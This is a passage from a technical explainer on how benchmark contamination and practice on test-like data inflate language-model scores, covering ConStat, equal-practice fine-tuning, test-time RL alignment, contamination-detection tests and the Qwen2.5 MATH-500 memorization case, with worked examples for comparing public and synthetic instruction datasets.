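In the researchers' example, a model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on the new version, a drop of only 12 points. But the original is the harder test in this case, and reference models that score 60% on the new version would be expected to score 37% on the original. The model's excess on the original is 35 points.

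Here is a smaller invented example with two fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

| Training data | Original test | New test | Drop | Expected original score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 60% | 55% | 5 pp | 59% | 1 pp |
| Synthetic dataset | 68% | 57% | 11 pp | 61% | 7 pp |

Judging by the reference models, the new test is about 4 points harder at this level. That explains most of the public model's drop but not the synthetic model's. The synthetic dataset's lead shrinks from 8 points to 2 on the new test.

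If each lead has a standard error of about 2 points, as in the earlier 500-question example, the standard error of the change in the lead is about 2.8 points. The 6-point change is just over two standard errors. Variation between training runs matters less here than in an ordinary comparison, because a run that happens to produce a better model overall raises its score on both tests.

#### How well the method works

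Dekoninck and colleagues tried the method on 61 models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. With newly generated questions of the same kind, the method detected 98% of these models. With reworded questions, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. On GSM8K, the test with reworded questions missed the models trained on reworded questions or for only one epoch. The test with newly generated questions missed only one of the 18 GSM8K models, one trained at a lower learning rate. Newly generated questions are the better choice because leaked questions in a real dataset may well be reworded, and the model may train on them only a few times.

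The method's estimates of inflation also closely matched the researchers' measurements, which compared a model's scores on the half of a benchmark it had trained on with its scores on the other half. That comparison would miss the kind of inflation seen in the MuSR experiments, where leaked questions raised scores on both halves. All 61 models had also trained on leaked questions, so the detection rates don't measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

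*ConStat* defines contamination as a score that does not carry over, whether or not the training data contained test questions. This suits a developer who mainly wants to know whether a gain is useful, but a large excess doesn't prove that a dataset contains leaked questions. The result is especially hard to interpret when the new version is a different benchmark. For example, the method gave Microsoft's Phi-2 an excess of 36 points on GSM8K when MathQA was the comparison. The researchers suspect that much of this came from the difference in format, because MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer while GSM8K let the model reason first.

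The method measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so leakage in those models can hide leakage in the model under test. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the new questions and warn that a model probably finds its own questions easier. A student trained on that model's output might have the same advantage, so the teacher that generates a synthetic dataset should not also write the test.

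### Private tests and a study from quantum field theory

A benchmark's owner can also prevent ordinary leakage by keeping the questions secret. But Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders then can't verify the results, and that the owner may give some developers access and not others. New questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer, a risk that a researcher comparing datasets can avoid by running the fine-tuned models locally.

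*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (October 2026) is a good example of how to combine a private test with public ones. Woodward, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 1,000 physics problems written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained one version by SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the problems itself and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

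The researchers tested both versions on 480 problems adapted from textbooks and courses, 333 adapted from research manuscripts, and TPBench, a private set of theoretical physics problems written by people. The first two sets could have leaked if the base model had trained on the original books and manuscripts, or if Gemini had trained on them and reproduced parts of them in the training problems. TPBench could not have leaked in either way.

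| Test | Could it have leaked? | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and courses | Yes | 5.6 pp | 1.3 pp |
| Research manuscripts | Yes | 5.9 pp | 0.4 pp |
| TPBench | No | 5.7 pp | 3.3 pp |

If leakage had caused the gains, they should have been larger on the first two tests. But the gains from reinforcement learning were almost the same on all three, and SFT helped most on the private test. Woodward and colleagues reasonably conclude that leakage was not the main cause.

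The close agreement between 5.6, 5.9 and 5.7 is probably partly luck. The published error estimates cover the randomness in the model's answers but not the choice of questions or variation between training runs. The starting scores also differed, so the gain of 5.6 points from 8.8% on the textbook problems is proportionally much larger than the gain of 5.7 points from 25.7% on TPBench. That could reflect some leakage, or just that the textbook problems were closer to the subject of the training data.

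The study compares training methods, but the same design would work for comparing a public dataset with a synthetic one. It also shows why a held-out part of a synthetic dataset is a poor substitute for an independent test. On 80 held-out problems that Gemini had written from the same list of topics, SFT raised the score from 39.4% to 58.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it only to 54.1%. But reinforcement learning produced larger gains than SFT on all three sets that came from people.

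## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Training on data that resembles a test can still give a model an advantage when the test questions are new. For example, Woodward and colleagues' held-out Gemini problems were new to the model but written in a style that was already in its training data.

Learning the answer format alone can raise a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has a question about how many of a baker's 48 rolls are left, with the options A. 9, B. 12, C. 24 and D. 36, and gives credit only for the correct letter. A base model that correctly replies "There are 12 rolls left" gets no credit. After SFT on a dataset with many multiple-choice questions, on any subject, it replies "B", so its score rises even though its arithmetic is no better.

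Scores can also rise when the training data has little similarity to the benchmark. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) splits synthetic examples at a cosine similarity of 0.35 to GSM8K's questions and trains a separate model on each group. The two models improved on GSM8K at nearly the same rate. Near-copies therefore can't explain the gains, although the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned arithmetic or just how to present an answer.

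Some researchers treat such practice as a form of contamination. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, use the term for cases where a model is trained on examples of a task and then tested as if it had never seen the task. They searched the fine-tuning data of two early chat models built on Llama, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's data had 33 examples of the task in RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than Llama. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on another test for which they found no examples, so the number of examples is a poor guide to the gain.

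### Newer and older base models

The most thorough study of this problem, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), compares base models. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This includes adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores, but not training on the test questions themselves.

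They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is the compute used to pretrain it. The equation assumes that accuracy stays at r, the level expected from guessing, until log C reaches a threshold c, and then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is random noise. So θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

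The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public datasets for GSM8K. After three epochs, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests, and not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

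They repeated the comparison in several other settings:

| Comparison | Gap before practice | Size of gap after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models, MMLU | 7.3 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Newer and older base models, GSM8K | 19.1 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Newer and older chat models, MMLU | 6.3 pp | 0.1 pp |
| Newer and older chat models, GSM8K | 15.4 pp | 2.7 pp |
| Newer and older base models, MuSR | 1.5 pp | 0.0 pp |
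| Newer and older base models, MMLU Pro | 3.6 pp | 2.4 pp |
| Newer and older base models, hardest MATH problems | 1.6 pp | 1.3 pp |

Practice worked less well on the last two tests, where the gaps remained significant. One possible reason is that the practice didn't match the test closely enough. MMLU Pro has ten answer options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

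#### Creating the gap on purpose

To check their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only older models and trained a copy of each on the practice data for one epoch. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received the full practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

This shows that the method can remove an advantage that came from practice, but not that it would preserve one that came from something else, because the two groups differed only in how much of the same data they had seen. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher after practice, so the method did not make all models equal, which is a better sign that it preserves other advantages.

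#### Changing the format

A second experiment tested whether leaked questions could explain the gap instead. ARC, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually don't show a model the options. The grader measures the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. In this format, called cloze evaluation, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on the questions for MMLU reduced these gaps to about a point.

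The newer models' lead on MMLU also fell, from about 7 points to less than 1, when the test used the cloze format. If they had memorized the answers, they should have kept some of their lead in either format. More likely, they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

This argument is weaker for GSM8K, which has no multiple-choice format to remove. The practice data for GSM8K was also larger than most datasets a developer might want to compare. Training on 600,000 worked problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the form of the test, so the fact that the gap closed doesn't show that the newer models' lead came only from format.

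### More consistent rankings

If unequal practice distorts scores, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and used separate validation questions to choose the best settings for each.

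The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. However, the researchers had left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve many of the models, so the method may work less well on an arbitrary benchmark.

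Zhang and colleagues call a model's score after practice its "potential", to distinguish it from the model's performance as released. Potential appears to depend mostly on pretraining. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after practice, up from 70% before, and that factor rose with pretraining compute.

Giving every model the same practice is useful for choosing a base model, but it may mislead someone comparing instruction datasets. In one of the study's rankings on question answering, the base model Gemma-2-9B came 1st and its instruction-tuned version 17th before practice, and they came 1st and 2nd after it. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. In these cases, practice removed most of the difference that instruction tuning had made. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model on different datasets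 may therefore also end up close together, whatever the datasets taught them.

### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so researchers have to find practice data elsewhere, and their choice can change the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, including OpenThoughts3. Its accuracy on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They treat this as a defect of using SFT for practice. A researcher comparing datasets is trying to measure this same effect, and a difference this large means that the practice set could easily affect accuracy more than the datasets being compared.

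Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single example whose answer is known. It generates 32 responses at a time, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This teaches the model how to present an answer.
2. The model practises on the test questions without their answers. It again generates 32 responses to each question, and training rewards those that give the most common answer.

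If 20 of the 32 responses to the baker's question end in 12, training makes 12 more likely, and it would do the same for the wrong answer 36 if that were the most common. So the second stage mainly makes a model more consistent, and it helps only where the model's most common answer is already correct.

The first stage prevents a serious failure. On a medical diagnosis benchmark with four possible conditions, a small Qwen model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Nearly all of these responses earned the reward because they agreed with each other.

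#### A 27-point lead that nearly disappeared

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it, using SFT, reinforcement learning or both. The fine-tuned models' published scores averaged 27.07 points higher than the base model's. After alignment, the average gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones.

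They found a similar pattern with a small Llama model:

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, aligned | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Gap | 49.4 pp | 5.8 pp | 14.6 pp | 2.9 pp |

The score of 0.6% clearly wasn't due to a lack of mathematical ability, since the model can reach 40.5% with one worked example and no other answers. But the fine-tuned model kept a lead of 5.8 points on MATH-500, which could be a real improvement. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, either because the extra training harmed it slightly or because the published score came from more favourable test settings. Because the "before" scores come from other papers, some of the change in the gaps may be due to differences in testing.

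DeepSeek's distilled model kept a consistent advantage over the Qwen base model after alignment. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in ways that remain after equal practice. This is encouraging for synthetic data, since the model learned from another model's reasoning traces. The true advantage may be larger than measured, because they limited answers to 3,072 tokens and models trained on such traces often need more.

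#### Did the models just learn the test?

Practising on the test questions, even without answers, might raise scores only on those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel ran the second stage on 250 questions from MATH-500 and tested the models on the other 250. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the held-out questions than on the practised ones.

The check rules out much overfitting to particular questions, but it doesn't rule out recall of answers memorized in pretraining, because both halves were equally available on the web. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give reason to worry about such recall in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

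They also found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen's score on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave a reliable improvement. Practice may therefore help a Qwen model retrieve answers it has already seen. If so, the base model may have caught up with the fine-tuned ones partly because they could all recall the same answers. The Llama results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but results on a test newer than the base model would be better evidence.

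The method also doesn't suit programming, because it relies on majority voting and two correct programs rarely match. For a small model on GSM8K, however, it was faster than practice by SFT, taking 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing rather than 32 times as long.

### Comparing two instruction datasets

To apply this to a public and a synthetic dataset, a researcher fine-tunes the same base model on each, gives both models the same practice and compares their scores before and after. The untouched base model should get the practice as well. The practice data must not come from either dataset, and it needs the same search for test questions as they do. In this invented example, the researcher also varies the amount of practice:

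| Practice examples | Base model | Public dataset | Synthetic dataset | Synthetic dataset's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 60% | 68% | 8 pp |
| 500 | 55% | 64% | 69% | 5 pp |
| 5,000 | 60% | 66% | 70% | 4 pp |
| 100,000 | 74% | 75% | 75% | 0 pp |

The first 500 examples remove 3 points of the lead. Those points probably came from familiarity with the test, because so few examples can't teach much arithmetic. Training on 5,000 examples removes only one more point, which suggests that the remaining lead of about 4 points has some other cause. With 100,000 examples the lead is gone, but the base model has also caught up. That much practice has probably taught all three models arithmetic, so the scores no longer measure what either dataset contributed. A researcher who ran only the experiments in the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the whole lead came from familiarity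 with the test.

The models should therefore get as little practice as possible, but enough that a little more wouldn't change the lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make the second condition explicit in their causal analysis, which assumes that the benefit of practice levels off. Otherwise, a model that had practised before would still be ahead.

#### When practice erases a real difference

More training can damage what a model learned earlier. In the study of 56 models, accuracy fell after practice for several, and the researchers had to lower the learning rate for them. All of these were newer models, the group whose advantage was in question. To check that this hadn't biased the result, the researchers gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU. The gap between newer and older models was still within about half a point of zero.

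A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model has lost knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an earlier task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Brief retraining on half of the earlier task's data restored the model's ability to answer the other half. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) warns that accuracy at a single point in training can't show whether knowledge is lost or only hidden. When two datasets are compared, practice before the test could hide what one of them taught and make the two look equal.

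Further training can also change which dataset looks best. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) varied the SFT data and settings, then gave the models the same reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Choosing the shortest examples raised a Mistral model's score fastest during SFT but led to a lower final score than choosing at random. For Qwen3, using more SFT examples substantially raised the score after SFT but made no difference to the final score. Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems is much more training than format practice, but these results show that two datasets can lead to equal final scores without having taught the same things.

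One way to avoid overwriting is to mix the same practice examples into both datasets before SFT, so there is no later stage of training. This changes both datasets slightly, but in the same way.

It also helps to include two models that are known to differ. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) pretrained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. On a multiple-choice test of that material, the models scored 43.6% and 33.9%. The filter might also have removed multiple-choice questions, so both models were then given practice on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, again without the sensitive material. The scores rose to 45.6% and 35.8%, and the gap stayed at almost 10 points.

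So practice can leave a real difference in knowledge intact, although it lowered both models' MMLU scores by 2 to 3 points. But that difference came from pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, and what a model learns from a much smaller SFT dataset may be easier to overwrite.

#### When equal scores reflect a ceiling

Two models can also score the same because the test is too easy to show a difference between them. If both reach 97% after practice, the researcher needs harder questions.

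Majority voting creates a less obvious ceiling. Suppose one model answers the baker's question correctly 60% of the time, with its wrong answers spread over several numbers, and another answers it correctly 90% of the time. The correct answer, 12, will almost certainly win the vote for both models, so training pushes both towards 100%. This removes a difference in reliability that mattered to anyone who asks a question only once. Comparing the models' majority answers before any practice can reveal the problem. If those answers were already equally accurate, one dataset had probably made its model more reliable without enabling it to solve more problems.

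### Is task familiarity a real gain?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the high-altitude training that gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. By analogy, developers should be free to train on common tasks, and a fair comparison should give every model the same preparation.

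A more positive argument is that instruction data is meant to bring common tasks into training. If users often ask for summaries, a dataset that gives a model practice in summarizing makes the model more useful to them.

Practice on one kind of task can also carry over to others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on programming tasks raised scores by 7.6 to 20.0 points on four benchmarks released after the training data was collected. Scores also rose by more than 14 points on two benchmarks that ran the model in software it hadn't used in training. Some of these benchmarks are small, and one gain came from only four more solved tasks, but the combined improvement on the newer benchmarks was significant.

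The opposing argument is that practice can be so narrow that it helps only with the test. *HITCH* (2026) describes a model that operates a humanoid robot. General training had raised its success rate to 51.1% on one benchmark and 42.5% on another. Adding ten demonstrations of each of the first benchmark's tasks raised the first score to 98.9% and lowered the second to 28.8%. Every added demonstration began with picking up an object from a table, and the robot became worse at tasks such as opening a door. (When the model reasoned before acting, the second score fell much less, from 41.3% to 38.8%.)

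It can also be unclear which ability practice has improved. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that further training mainly teaches models to attempt tasks and hand in something that can be graded. The training partly rewarded this directly, and the researchers didn't run a version without that reward. Finishing a task is useful to a user, but it isn't the same as being able to solve a harder one.

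Both sides are partly right, because benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble what people want from a model. Few users need a model to choose between A, B, C and D, so a gain that disappears in another format is worth little to them. Solving arithmetic word problems is closer to a real use, and practice at it can be real learning if it also helps with problems that look different. Training on versions of MuSR's own mysteries raises scores on MuSR, but it has not been shown to help with problems that look different.

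If training on 500 freely available practice examples would give the public dataset's model most of the synthetic dataset's advantage, that advantage still matters to someone using the finished model, but it is a poor reason to pay for the synthetic dataset. A developer needs the scores from before practice to choose between two finished models, and the scores from after practice to decide which dataset to build on.

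## Testing the model when the training data cannot be searched

Giving models equal practice before a test can't remove answers that a model has already memorized. A researcher might delete every benchmark match from both instruction datasets and still get inflated scores because the base model's pretraining data included the benchmark. Most developers keep their pretraining data secret, and the teacher's training data is usually secret too, so researchers look for signs of exposure in the model's own behaviour.

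### How the tests work

#### Completing a truncated question

The researcher gives the model the start of a test question, such as "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells", and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. In a version called guided completion, the prompt also names the benchmark. These tests need only the model's text output, so they work on commercial models.

A model can complete some questions it has never seen because their endings are easy to guess. For example, many word problems about selling rolls end with "How many rolls are left?" The researcher should therefore compare the completion rate on the benchmark with the rate on questions too new for the model to have seen.

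#### Comparing the original with reworded text

Training on a text makes its exact wording more probable. For a test question x and k reworded versions x₁ to xₖ, the researcher can calculate

D = log p(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

where each log probability is an average per token. If the model gives "sells three quarters of them" a much higher probability than "sells 75% of them", it may have seen the original. This test needs token probabilities, which any open-weight model provides but a commercial service may not.

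Simpler versions use only the original text. One measures perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Another, called Zlib, divides a similar measure by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data just because it is easy to predict.

Wei and colleagues describe reworded questions as an approximation of text the model hasn't seen. The approximation fails if the training data contained reworded questions, as synthetic data often does. The original questions may also be better written than the paraphrases.

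#### Checking for the published order

Most benchmarks are files with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no reason to find it more likely than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Split the benchmark into consecutive blocks, for example 50.
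2. Calculate the log probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. Test whether the published order scores higher on average across the blocks.

Unlike the others, this test has a known false-alarm rate. To check its sensitivity, Oren and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the detection threshold was about four copies.

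The guarantee holds only if the published order really is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several 7-billion-parameter chat models and flagged multilingual benchmarks including XQuAD. But XQuAD has several questions about each passage, so its published order might look more natural even to a model that had never seen it. (The base version of Gemma was not flagged, which counts somewhat against this explanation.)

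Developers usually shuffle instruction data before training, which removes a benchmark's original order. The order test is therefore mainly useful for finding leaks in pretraining.

#### Measuring how concentrated the answers are

A model that has memorized a solution should write nearly the same thing every time. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) describes a test based on this idea, called CDD. The model first answers with no randomness, always choosing the most likely token, and then answers 50 more times with some randomness. The researcher counts how many tokens would have to change to turn each random answer into the first one. The score is the share of random answers that differ from the first by at most 5%, or five tokens in an answer of 100.

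CDD needs only text output. However, a confident model may also give nearly identical answers to an easy question that it has never seen.

### Reliability after fine-tuning

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent evaluation in *OLMo-Detect*. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, so they knew which texts the models had seen. They matched these with unseen texts of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. A classifier using only the words could not tell the seen texts from the unseen ones. They then ran the tests on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

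They measured reliability by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Test | What it needs | AUC, all data | AUC, post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Original against altered text | Token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.55 |
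| Concentration of answers (CDD) | Text output | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Guided completion | Text output | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Quiz on the original wording | Text output | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The tests that can be run on commercial models did no better than guessing, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check a closed teacher model. Checking a test's accuracy on such a model is also hard because, as *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, outsiders don't know what the model was trained on.

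The tests worked much better on mathematics problems written for datasets. The eight most effective tests averaged 0.88 on GSM8K questions, each of which appeared about six times in training. A researcher who suspects a GSM8K leak therefore has a reasonable chance of finding it, at least if the wording is unchanged.

The comparison text has to be well matched. When Shi and colleagues chose seen texts without matching them, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. A difference in style between an old benchmark and newly written questions could therefore look like a leak.

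Sela tested leaks introduced by fine-tuning itself, in models with up to 410 million parameters. The training data contained 300 ordinary examples and 100 test items, with each test item repeated up to ten times. These are the accuracies for the largest model on GSM8K, where guessing gives 50%:

| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with few added parameters | 1 | 50% | 58% |
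| LoRA with few added parameters | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| All parameters | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All parameters | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only when the model had memorized whole solutions. Across three benchmarks, its accuracy exceeded 55% in 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity exceeded 55% in 26. Even the good results are optimistic, because Sela chose the cut-off between "seen" and "unseen" with the correct labels available. The leaks were also recent and made up at least a quarter of the examples, which probably explains why perplexity did so much better here than on OLMo 2.

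In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that later training with reinforcement learning made leak detection less accurate but left most of the score inflation in place.

### Why a negative result shows little

A positive result from a well-controlled test is evidence that the model saw the questions or something very close to them. It doesn't show how many points the exposure added. A negative result may mean only that the test was too weak.

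Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate how weak. Suppose a test should raise false alarms no more than 5% of the time and detect a real leak 80% of the time. The smallest share of leaked questions it can detect is roughly

α ≈ 2.486 / (e √m)

Here m is the number of questions tested. The value e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC can be converted into e. For a benchmark of 500 questions, this gives:

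| AUC | e | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.66 | 7% of the benchmark |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 0.59 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | None, even if the whole benchmark leaked |

Suppose 9% of the questions leaked and the model would otherwise have got half of those wrong. The leak could then add 4.5 points to its score, enough to explain a 4-point lead. A test with an AUC of 0.68 would usually miss the leak.

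The true limits are probably worse, because the formula assumes a large supply of matched unseen questions. With only 500, the smallest detectable shares rise by about 40%. Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable for planning small audits. They cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits (60%) were correct.

Positive results also need some care. Oren and colleagues tested several public models on eight benchmarks, and their lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science benchmark ARC. That would look strong if it were the only test, but it is borderline after dozens of tests.

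### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The case of Qwen2.5 is much clearer. Wu and colleagues ran their completion test with different shares of each MATH-500 question, and also on LiveMathBench, using a version released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly:

| Model | MATH-500, given 80% | MATH-500, given 60% | MATH-500, given 40% | LiveMathBench, given 60% |
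|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

Some short endings are easy to guess, as Llama's 17.8% shows. But Qwen2.5-Math reproduced the last 60% of a mathematics problem word for word in 39% of cases, which nobody could do by guessing, so it must have seen many of these questions. Given the first 60% of each question, it also completed the text of six of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025.

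Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3. Repeating a Qwen2.5 experiment on Qwen3, as many studies do, is therefore a poor check for memorization.

They also studied why reinforcement learning with random rewards raises Qwen's score on MATH-500 but not reliably on newly generated arithmetic. Their program generates expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and kept 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, while reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

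The proposed explanation is that the training method limits how far one update can usefully change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.50 is held between 0.40 and 0.60. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing pushes it back down. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen outputs that were already very likely, including memorized answers.

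Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The memorization is hard to dispute, but it may not account for the whole gain. The base model scores much worse when its prompt uses the official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it had without that format. The arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. For example, their answers are often long decimals, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers.

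### How fine-tuning can bring back a leak

If a base model has memorized a benchmark, its score before fine-tuning may not show it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models and two small Gemma 3 models. They continued pretraining two versions of each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and planted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens of only one version's data.

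The contaminated models' scores jumped when training reached the planted questions. But after more than 23 billion further tokens, the gap between the contaminated and clean versions had almost disappeared, so anyone who compared them then might have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, which did not include the test questions. They used SFT in one set of runs and reinforcement learning in another. The contaminated models again scored higher, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case and by up to 4. SFT produced a larger gap than reinforcement learning for every model except the smallest.

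Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on HumanEval and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After SFT, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on these tests, so their lead on GSM8K and MBPP probably came only from the leaked questions. After reinforcement learning, they kept an advantage on the new tests, though a smaller one than on GSM8K and MBPP. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the models learned something more general from the leaked questions during reinforcement learning. That is possible, but a model that has memorized GSM8K's solutions might also do better on altered versions of the same questions.

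The individual gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at an accuracy near 50% the 95% interval extends about 3.8 points on either side of each gap. The researchers also trained each version only once. The result is believable mainly because the gaps are in the same direction across different models and both kinds of task.

Fine-tuning can also weaken memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes very small models pretrained with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned on MATH's training questions. Fine-tuning lowered the test set loss of models pretrained with fewer than ten copies and raised it for those with more than ten. The models whose loss rose still improved on most sets of altered problems, so they seem to have learned mathematics while forgetting the memorized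 solutions.

### What this means for comparing datasets

It is tempting to think that leakage in a shared base model cancels out, since both fine-tuned models inherit it. But it cancels only if both datasets bring back the same amount. If q is the score a dataset would produce without any leakage and r is the number of points from memorized questions, the gap between datasets A and B is

(q_A − q_B) + (r_A − r_B)

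Suppose a model scores 4 points higher on a benchmark after fine-tuning on synthetic data than after fine-tuning on public data. If recalling answers it memorized before fine-tuning adds 3 points to the first score and 1 point to the second, the synthetic data's real advantage is 2 points. This can happen even if neither dataset contains any test questions.

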